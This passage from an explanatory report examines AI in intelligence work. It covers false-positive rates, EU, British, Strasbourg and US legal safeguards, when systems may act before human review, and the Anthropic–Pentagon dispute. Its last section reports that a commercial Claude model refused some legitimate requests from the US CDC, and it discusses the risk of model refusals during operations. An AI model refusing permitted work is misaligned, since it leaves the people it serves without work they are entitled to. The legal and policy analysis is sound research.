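Arguments on both sides seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, while one-sided arguments mostly made them more willing to agree. But each group had only about 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Intelligence officers also know more about their work than these participants knew about physics, and they can look for further evidence.

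Still, an agency could easily require its agent to write the best innocent explanation for each chat it flags. This would help in the caterer's case only if the agent had found the evidence that clears her. Links to the original messages would be a useful safeguard, because the officer could open the rest of the chat and find the order for 300 cupcakes.

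## What must happen by law before anyone acts on an alert?

Most surveillance law covers either the collection of data or a final action such as an arrest. Much less law covers the steps in between, when an alert leads to a suspicion and then to an entry in a database. The European Union's rules on airline passengers are unusual because they require a person to check every match the software makes. British and American rules leave more to the agencies' judgement.

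### Airline passengers in the European Union

The passenger name record (PNR) directive, the EU law on screening airline bookings, requires staff to review each match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. The directive also bars them from processing data that reveal a passenger's race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation.

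The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) relied on this check when it accepted the scheme, ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends" on proper review. On that reasoning, a country whose reviewers approved every match without reading it could lose its legal justification for using the software. The court also limited the scheme to terrorism and serious crime, because ordinary crime can't justify such a serious intrusion on privacy.

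The court also ruled that officials' software may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have issued a notice about, according to the court's press release, which IEU Monitoring reposted. When officials search for patterns, they may not use a self-learning system that can change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judgment, as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, also objects that AI can be so opaque that nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, who then has no effective way to challenge the result in court.

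It is less clear how the ruling would apply to software like SKYNET's random forest. Engineers could freeze the program after training it and have an official approve the final version, so it would no longer change its own criteria. But the court's objection to opacity would remain, because the program combines the votes of many decision trees and a reviewer would struggle to say which facts about a passenger mattered. A simple rule such as "paid in cash and took an indirect route" would satisfy the court on both points, even if it flagged more innocent people.

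The judgment also requires member states to set clear and precise rules for the individual reviews. Otherwise, one officer might clear everybody who has booked a return flight while another clears nobody, and the outcome for a passenger would depend on which officer did the review.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that this exclusion lets governments avoid the Act's safeguards. These include bans on some uses of AI and assessments of how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights.

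The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so the Act could cover a program when police use it to look for burglars but not when an intelligence service uses it to look for spies. Passenger screening could fall inside or outside the Act. Prabu and Wisniak think its algorithms should in principle need a fundamental rights assessment, but that a government might avoid this by classifying them as national security tools.

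Governments can interpret "national security" very broadly. In 2018 a Spanish civil society group, Civio, asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused on grounds of national security, and Civio won access only when the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 2025.

The AI Act's exclusion has some limits. In data retention cases, the CJEU has held that a threat to national security must be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a government can order companies to keep everyone's communications data temporarily. Prabu and Wisniak want courts to apply the same standard to AI, but acknowledge that it is an open question whether those rulings extend that far. The exclusion also removes only the duties in the AI Act, so an agency that screens airline passengers must still follow the PNR directive, and one that intercepts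 messages must still respect human rights law.

### Necessity and proportionality in Britain

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 contains most of Britain's rules on digital surveillance. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) explains that agencies may use the Act's powers only when doing so is necessary and proportionate, in the interests of national security, economic wellbeing or the fight against serious crime. Judging proportionality involves asking whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim, and whether the intrusion strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

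The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, an independent watchdog, has to approve warrants to intercept a target's communications, hack a device or collect data in bulk. The office approves a bulk warrant before any alert exists, so it doesn't know whom the software will later flag. If the software flags a taxi dispatcher's number and the agency wants to listen to the dispatcher's calls, it needs a second, targeted warrant, and someone outside the agency has to consider whether the evidence is good enough. But the office doesn't have to approve adding the dispatcher to a watchlist, which may do more harm than a few weeks of listening.

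Proportionality is also hard to judge without error rates. Suppose two programs search the same data for people planning a bombing. One flags 50 people, of whom 4 are plotters, and the other flags 500, of whom 5 are plotters. The second program finds one more plotter but exposes another 449 innocent people to an analyst's attention. Reasonable officials might disagree about which program is better, but they can't compare the two without estimates of these numbers.

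Janjeva and colleagues wrote a framework to help officials apply the proportionality test to software that analyses data an agency has already collected. They interviewed 14 people from government agencies, law enforcement and the legal profession, and asked them to make decisions in three fictitious scenarios. The resulting questions concern six factors:

- datasets
- results
- human inspection
- tool design
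- data management
- timelines and resources

Human inspection can count for or against a system. An analyst who reads the dispatcher's messages may realise that they are about taxis, but the software alone would not have shown them to anyone. An agency that reviews every alert more carefully may therefore make fewer mistakes but intrude more on the people it clears.

Janjeva and colleagues also warn that intrusion can accumulate when automated systems feed into one another over a long time. One program might pick out the dispatcher's number, a second might map the dispatcher's friends, and a third might score each friend's travel. An official could find each step proportionate without ever considering how much the three together had intruded on a family with no link to terrorism.

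The framework supplements the existing system of authorisation, and officials can ignore it without breaking the law. British law therefore gives an agency good reasons to have a person look at an alert, but unlike EU law, it has no general rule requiring a person to review each one.

### Bulk interception and the Strasbourg court

Britain and every EU country must also follow the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception by Britain in *Big Brother Watch* and by Sweden in *Centrum för rättvisa*. The court divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency intercepts communications and stores them briefly, then searches them with selectors. Analysts examine the matches, and the agency then keeps, uses or shares the results.

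The right to private life applies at all four stages, but the court considered the intrusion greater at each successive stage and the need for safeguards strongest at the last. Someone within the agency must therefore authorise in advance the use of any selector that identifies a particular person, such as the dispatcher's phone number. Britain's older rules didn't require this, which was one reason the court ruled against Britain.

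In both cases, the court used a new test with eight parts. National law must define:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using material
5. the precautions for sharing it
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must delete material
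7. supervision by an independent authority
8. independent review afterwards

None of the eight parts concerns how often the selection is wrong, so a country could in theory satisfy all of them even if 99.9% of its software's alerts were false.

Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the European Court of Human Rights has largely stopped testing whether mass surveillance is justified. They think judges should ask whether an intrusion leaves the core of the affected right intact, has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and brings benefits that outweigh its harm. In their view, the court now examines only the legal basis and accepts Western governments' claims about the rest. It called bulk interception "valuable" and of "vital importance" to security without public evidence of how well it worked.

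They doubt that it works well for finding unknown terrorists, because terrorists are so rare among the people whose messages an agency collects. They cite SURVEILLE, a European research project that in 2015 gave mass surveillance a medium score for usefulness at best. They also re-examine six British success stories that a government reviewer published that year. They believe that in at least four of them, the authorities used bulk data to investigate somebody who was already a suspect.

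The argument from rarity is arithmetically sound, but it doesn't prove that these searches are useless. Ish and colleagues' example of image searches showed that a detector can save analysts a great deal of time even if most of its alerts are false. But when the alerts are about people, each false one means examining the private life of somebody who has done nothing wrong. Duroy and Scheinin's stronger argument is that a court can't weigh benefit against harm without asking for evidence of both. The six success stories are weak evidence either way, because the published versions are short and censored.

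Some legal scholars defend the court's approach, arguing that an international court has to leave room for national decisions and that judges may be better at checking procedures than at deciding how useful a spying programme is. In a 2022 case against Bulgaria, the court held that safeguards must work in practice as well as exist in law. If it applied that principle strictly to bulk interception, it could ask whether analysts examine the alerts before approving them. Duroy and Scheinin think it is unclear, however, whether the principle extends to mass surveillance in every country.

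### What changed in the United States

In October 2024 President Biden's administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security, along with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework divided risky uses of AI into prohibited and "high-impact" ones, depending on the threat they posed to interests such as privacy, civil liberties and safety. FedScoop reported that the prohibited uses included estimating casualties and detecting a person's emotional state, and Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) gave suppressing free speech as another example. Agencies could use high-impact AI but had to assess the risks and monitor the system, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a summary in AGORA's database of AI policies.

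President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which covers the framework. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but keeps several safeguards:

- AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
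- Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.
- Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and the laws that protect Americans' privacy.
- Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for meeting these obligations.

The memorandum doesn't list high-impact uses, mention false positives or require a person to review an alert. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed. An agency could hardly do that for a detector without tracking false alerts, but it can choose how to track them.

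Much depends on documents the memorandum ordered. A policy on governing AI in national security systems and an annex to it were due in early September, and standard methods for testing such systems were due a month later. The policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, so it could restore some of the 2024 requirements. The annex is classified, so the public can't check what it adds or removes.

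Experts disagree about how much has changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, are more positive. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both approve of making leaders accountable. Horowitz, who also ran the aircraft experiments on automation bias, sees more continuity than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memorandum doesn't settle who decides which surveillance is unlawful, and wants Congress to do it.

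Accountability works best for errors that somebody notices. Investigators can ask which commander approved an air strike that hit the wrong house, but there may never be an inquiry if a dispatcher spends three years on a watchlist because of five phone calls.

Individual departments have more specific rules. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and seizures, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive covers the department's intelligence units and requires human oversight when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects matters such as a person's privacy or civil rights.

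Both rules leave gaps. An alert may lead an officer to open a file on the dispatcher and then act on what is in it. The department could argue that the alert was never the principal basis for acting, although nobody would have opened the file without it. The directive treats translation software as a support function, so it doesn't count as a sole basis. But if the software mistranslates a message as a threat and an officer arrests a man over it, the only evidence against him is an AI output.

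Since September 2026 the department's chief AI officer has also been able to waive any requirement in the directive, including a ban, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons and coordinate with other officials. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). He objects that there is no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date.

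Even a rule without exceptions may have little effect if nobody is responsible for following it. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools to identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's guidelines, from a 2021 memo, encourage such monitoring but aren't binding. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. These were military projects, some at an early stage, so the findings may not apply to intelligence agencies.

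### Why people seldom find out

Someone who doesn't know about an alert can't challenge it. If a reviewer dismisses the alert, the agency has no obvious reason to contact the person. If the reviewer upholds it, the agency will usually want to keep the suspicion secret, because disclosing it could warn a real terrorist. Most people who do find out notice a consequence first, such as an airline refusing to let them board, and even they may not learn what caused it.

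The CJEU took a small step towards notification in its passenger-records judgment, which held that individuals must be able to decide, with knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. According to Verfassungsblog, this implies that authorities should notify passengers whose matches have passed human review. Neither the directive nor most national laws expressly require this, and passengers whom the reviewers had cleared would still not be notified.

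In Britain, section 231 of the Investigatory Powers Act requires the commissioner to tell people about a serious error that concerns them, if this is in the public interest. An error here means a failure to comply with a legal requirement, so if an agency follows every rule and still flags the wrong person, there may be no error to report.

American law gives such people little recourse. The White House memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A plaintiff who relies on the Constitution or another law must still have *standing*, which means an actual or imminent concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

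Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist named in the SKYNET slides, knew more than most people in this position because a leak had revealed the NSA's suspicions. His lawsuit against the US government still illustrates how hard it can be to establish standing. The slides don't show what anyone did because of the suspicions, and the government holds the records that might connect the score to an injury.

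Rahinah Ibrahim's treatment at San Francisco airport was a much more visible injury, and her case did reach trial, but the FBI's original mistake still took years to become known.

### Who has to count the errors?

None of these rules obliges an intelligence agency to publish its false-positive rate or its precision. They differ in how close they come.

| Rules | Duty to measure false positives | Duty to publish them |
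|---|---|---|
| EU passenger records | Partial: countries must count the passengers they screen and those they select for further examination | None specifically |
| EU AI Act | None for systems used only for national security | None for such systems |
| British surveillance law | None specifically, though proportionality is hard to judge without an estimate | None |
| Strasbourg's eight-part test | None | None |
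| US memorandum of 2026 | Agencies must test systems, but it names no error rate | None |

Article 20 of the PNR directive requires countries to send the European Commission passenger statistics every year. The legal minimum doesn't include matches that reviewers rejected, but the Commission published figures from both before and after review. Without the pre-review figures, nobody outside the screening units could have worked out that most matches were wrong.

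Agencies have a reasonable argument for keeping some numbers secret. If a smuggler knew that a system missed 90% of people who booked through a certain website, he would book there. But the Commission's figures show the share of rejected matches without revealing the patterns, so they would be of little use to him. An intelligence agency could publish a similar figure for each broad type of alert, or give it to a watchdog if it was too sensitive to publish.

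A law requiring an agency to report how many alerts its reviewers reject would also have to require it to report how many approved alerts later turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, if officials treated a high rejection rate as a failure, reviewers could lower the rate by approving more false alerts. To count those errors, the agency would have to keep checking people after it had decided they were suspicious.

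## When should a system be allowed to act before a person has looked?

Almost everyone in this debate says people should make the important decisions, but they disagree about which decisions are important and how much a system may do unsupervised.

### The case for speed

NSCAI, the US commission on AI, took one of the boldest positions when it called for agencies to automate every stage of the intelligence cycle "to the greatest extent possible" and run all their data through AI before any analyst saw it. Systems would send out finished products at machine speed, in formats that other agencies' systems could use "without manual intervention". Its main reason was that the volume of data threatened to overwhelm analysts. If an agency collects a million messages and its staff can read a thousand, requiring a person to look first leaves 999,000 unread.

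But each manual step is also a chance for somebody to notice a mistake. If one agency's software labels a taxi dispatcher a terrorist associate and three allies' systems import the label automatically, the error spreads before anyone has checked it. People who summarise reports, though, tend to leave out the doubts, whereas a machine-readable record could still include the original score when it reaches the airport. Automatic sharing could therefore spread mistakes faster but also make them easier to trace.

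Speed matters most in cyber security, where an intruder can copy a database while an analyst is still reading the alert. Babuta and colleagues, who are cautious about many other uses of AI, write that modern attacks require a far faster response than human decision-making allows.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said that the nation that best harnesses technology will determine the global future. He said the CIA can't wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists, and will instead "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". Buying a major piece of technology used to take up to two years, plus at least nine months for a security assessment, and Ratcliffe wants to complete most purchases within six months. He also described the CIA's search for an American airman whose jet had gone down in Iran.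 Delay in such a search can be fatal, though he didn't say whether AI played any part.

Letting a system act first and correcting its mistakes later works well for a tool whose mistakes are obvious, such as a translator that produces gibberish, but badly for one that puts the wrong people on a watchlist, because the agency may never learn that it was wrong. The FBI agent who ticked the wrong boxes on Rahinah Ibrahim's form found out nine years later. Supporters of acting quickly can reply that delay also causes harm that goes unnoticed. If a bomb goes off while a warning is waiting for review, nobody may ever connect the two.

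Ratcliffe was mostly talking about buying and trying out technology, which is different from letting it act alone. He added that "only people can decide which path to follow". His deputy, Michael Ellis, has also said that humans will continue to make the important decisions, according to The Decoder. Neither has said publicly which decisions count as important.

The US military may go further. Insurance Journal (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes revised Pentagon principles that would let AI initiate action while people monitor it. People now take the first step, so the change would move them from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in an area that includes choosing targets.

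### Can software predict what a person will do?

Babuta and colleagues would let AI gather material from many sources and flag it for people, but they found no use in which it could replace human judgement. They were especially doubtful about software that tries to predict whether a particular person will turn violent. Terrorist attacks are rare, so the software has few past cases to learn from, and the attackers' backgrounds, behaviour and motives vary widely.

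The best evidence against this view, which Babuta and colleagues themselves discuss, is that statistical formulas usually predict better than experts who rely on unstructured judgement. Psychological studies have found this in many fields since the 1950s. If an agency refuses to use a formula, its officers still have to decide which suspects to watch, and their choices may be worse.

Critics of these studies argue that a formula's accuracy across a group is misleading when an official has to judge one person. Methods that include some professional judgement have done better than purely statistical ones at assessing the risk of violence. Babuta and colleagues also cite a large collaborative project to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which the best machine-learning predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark, despite rich data.

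A formula can predict terrorism better than an experienced officer and still be too inaccurate to justify arrests. Suppose an agency is investigating 1,000 people, ten of whom will attack. The formula picks out 100 people, including five of the ten, and the officer picks out 100, including three. The formula is better, so the agency should probably use it to help decide whom to watch. But 95 of the people the formula picked, and 97 of those the officer picked, will never attack anyone, so being on either list is a terrible reason to arrest someone.

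Lord Anderson, who reviewed the work of MI5 and the police after the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, was more hopeful about behavioural analytics. Babuta and colleagues quote his view that it may find new suspects as well as help assess known ones. Some of the signs he had in mind were immediate preparations, such as trying to get a gun. He thought vaguer signs, such as personal frustrations, might be useful for people already under suspicion. Software that flags someone trying to buy a gun is closer to detecting a plot than to predicting one, so it avoids much of the difficulty of prediction.

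AI has also improved a lot since 2020, when Babuta and colleagues cited GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, as an example of rapid progress. AI agents can now read a suspect's whole correspondence and look up the people in it. That makes it much harder to defend a general claim that software can't replace human judgement. It should also help agencies discover plans people have already made. But better software doesn't increase the number of past terrorists it can learn from, and it can't read about a decision the suspect hasn't made yet.

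### Is it less intrusive if only a machine looks?

Software can protect privacy by discarding harmless messages before an analyst reads them. Babuta and colleagues describe this argument and two objections to it. Some people consider analysis by an algorithm just as intrusive as analysis by a person. Software may also let an agency examine material it would never have had the staff to go through.

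Suppose analysts can read 1,000 messages a day. Without software, they choose 1,000 messages from people linked to suspects, and 990 turn out to be harmless. With software, the agency scans ten million messages, and the analysts read the 1,000 that it flags, of which 900 are harmless. They find ten times as many useful messages and read slightly fewer harmless ones. But the agency has screened nearly ten million messages that it would otherwise have left alone. Privacy would have improved much more if the agency had run the software only on the original 1,000 messages and the analysts had read only the ones the software flagged.

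Brian Leveson, Britain's investigatory powers commissioner, has the same concern. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* quotes his warning that AI could let investigations "cover far more individuals than was ever previously possible".

Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) studied British public opinion in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, using a survey of 3,554 adults and a citizens' panel of 33 people. Neither group had a strong preference between human and machine processing, according to EuropaWire (2025). More people supported than opposed national security agencies processing personal data, even identifiable medical records. But for every dataset in the survey, including public information, more than a fifth of adults were opposed. Younger people were less supportive. For example, 49% of those aged 18 to 34 supported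 the processing of public social media posts, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over.

Support for predictive tools was much lower, at only one person in ten, according to Computer Weekly, and the panel worried about accuracy and fairness. The public therefore seems closer to Babuta and colleagues than to NSCAI, and more worried about what agencies do with the data than about whether a machine does it.

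These answers deserve some weight because the agencies act in the public's name, but many people may not hold these views firmly. In the survey, 61% said they understood the agencies' work slightly or not at all. A majority can't consent on behalf of the minority whose messages the agencies scan. Marion Oswald, who worked on both British studies, argues that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody sees it.

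The argument that machine screening protects privacy is strongest for the messages the software discards, because no person reads them. A false positive sends a harmless person's message to a stranger to read. An agency could avoid this by letting the system act without human review, but most people would probably rather have an analyst read one of their jokes than lose their seat on a plane because of it.

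### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden told Wired about MonsterMind, an alleged NSA program for responding to foreign cyber attacks. Nobody has proved that it exists. According to Snowden, it was designed to search internet metadata for unusual patterns that suggest an attack and automatically block the hostile traffic from entering the United States. He said it could also strike back without a person's involvement.

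Snowden's main objection was that attackers can disguise where they are. If they route an attack through a hospital's computers in another country, MonsterMind might attack the hospital. The other country's government might then see the response as an unprovoked attack by the United States.

A system can block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, but it needs to know the true source to strike back at the right target. Suppose that 95% of the system's alerts are about real attacks, and that it correctly traces 80% of those attacks. If it struck back after every alert, only 76% of its counterattacks would hit the right target.

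Blocking also reduces the need to hurry, because staff can trace the source while the system keeps the traffic out. Supporters of automatic retaliation could argue that blocking sometimes fails and disabling the attacking computer may then be the only way to protect a power grid. But if that computer belongs to a hospital, disabling it could endanger patients, and the attackers could still use another one.

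Outsiders could also exploit an automatic counterattack. Someone who wanted to knock a hospital offline could fake an attack from its network so that the NSA's system would strike back at it. The same trick might fool a human officer, but an officer probably wouldn't approve a thousand such counterattacks in an hour.

Blocking can also do harm, because the hospital may need its connection to send scans to a specialist in Boston. But staff can restore the connection within minutes once someone notices the mistake. The harm to privacy would remain even if MonsterMind never made a mistake, because finding attacks this way could require the government to scan all traffic entering the country.

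### Comparing four actions

The ordinary threshold rule weighs a false alert against a missed threat. If a person will review the alert in any case, and the only question is whether the system should act in the meantime, the agency should instead consider how much harm a real threat could do during the wait. Suppose that the review takes an hour and always reaches the right answer. The system should act first if

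> probability of a threat > harm from an hour of mistaken action / (harm from an hour of mistaken action + harm from an hour of an unchecked threat)

Suppose an intruder with an hour's access to an office network would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour. The system should then disconnect the laptop if the probability of an intrusion is more than 1/51, or about 2%. If the suspicious computer runs a hospital's intensive care unit, wrongly disconnecting it might do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly disconnecting the laptop. The system should then wait for a person unless the probability is above 1,000/1,050, or about 95%.

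If the threat can't do any harm in the hour before a person looks, the probability required to act first is 100%, so even an excellent detector doesn't justify acting first. This is often true of travel bans, because a passenger who books on Monday for a Friday flight can't hijack the plane before Friday.

| Action | Time available | Harm if the alert is false | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
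| Blocking traffic | Often seconds | Usually a lost connection, but much worse for a hospital | Usually within minutes |
| Opening a file | Usually days | Loss of privacy, and a suspicion that may spread | Only if it can find every copy |
| Denying travel | Often days after booking, but minutes at the gate | A missed holiday, job or funeral | Partly |
| Ordering a strike | Hours or days if planned, seconds under fire | Deaths | No |

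Blocking traffic is the best case for letting a system act alone, especially on an agency's own network. Even there, the agency could exempt computers that people's lives depend on and make each block expire unless someone renews it.

Opening a file on someone can harm them even if they don't notice, because other officials may later treat the file's existence as evidence, as the State Department did with the FBI's investigation of Ibrahim. Waiting for a person to look first rarely does much harm. If an agency still wants to open files automatically, it could keep them out of shared databases and delete them after 30 days unless an analyst finds a reason to keep them.

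An agency can usually review a travel alert before the passenger reaches the airport. For last-minute bookings, the system could delay issuing a boarding pass while an officer looks at the evidence. A ten-minute delay is much less harmful than a ban.

A strike is different because a later review can't bring back someone killed by mistake. Waiting carries a real risk, since a target who escapes may kill people the next day, but the agency may be able to find the target again. The argument for acting before a person has examined the evidence is therefore very weak for planned strikes.

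The case for letting a system act first is stronger when a ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. People don't always make such decisions better than software does. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that they thought was descending towards them, although their combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. This is a reason to let people and software stop each other's mistakes, but it doesn't establish that software should fire by itself.

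Human monitoring, as in the Pentagon's revised principles, helps only if the person monitoring has time to intervene. If a missile hits its target after 20 seconds, an officer who needs a minute to check the evidence can't intervene in time, even if that officer is formally on the loop.

The formula also assumes a perfect reviewer, but real reviewers accept some false alerts as true. An agency gains less by waiting for reviewers who catch fewer mistakes. It might reasonably skip the review when the action is minor, but before a strike it should improve the review instead.

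### Can a supplier set limits?

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, which may have their own views about how far to trust it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed.

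US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on the two uses in dispute. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

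Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. According to Emil Michael, an under secretary there, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that Pentagon officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In an emergency, such a call could cause the delay that supporters of autonomy fear.

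The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. AFPI wants decisions about war to remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. Ellis has likewise said that the CIA won't let companies dictate how it uses their technology, according to The Decoder.

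The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could block the Pentagon's use of a model by technical means. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it, so the two limits existed only in the contract. But a supplier's training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to resolve the problem. A refusal during an attack would be more serious, though the Pentagon tests each model before using it and could check for refusals during those tests.

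On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the law Hegseth had used didn't cover Anthropic because it concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The judge said the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

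The government won the other case two to one on 25 September, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. That case concerned a different law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

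Neither ruling settles whether Claude is good enough to select targets or watch a population. The government has a good argument that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose isn't governing the country, as long as the government can buy from someone else. The option to buy elsewhere also makes a supplier's limits a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised its concerns.

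Seventeen former national security officials think the penalty will make such safeguards even rarer. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can promise safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the September ruling doesn't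 ban Claude from the rest of the government.
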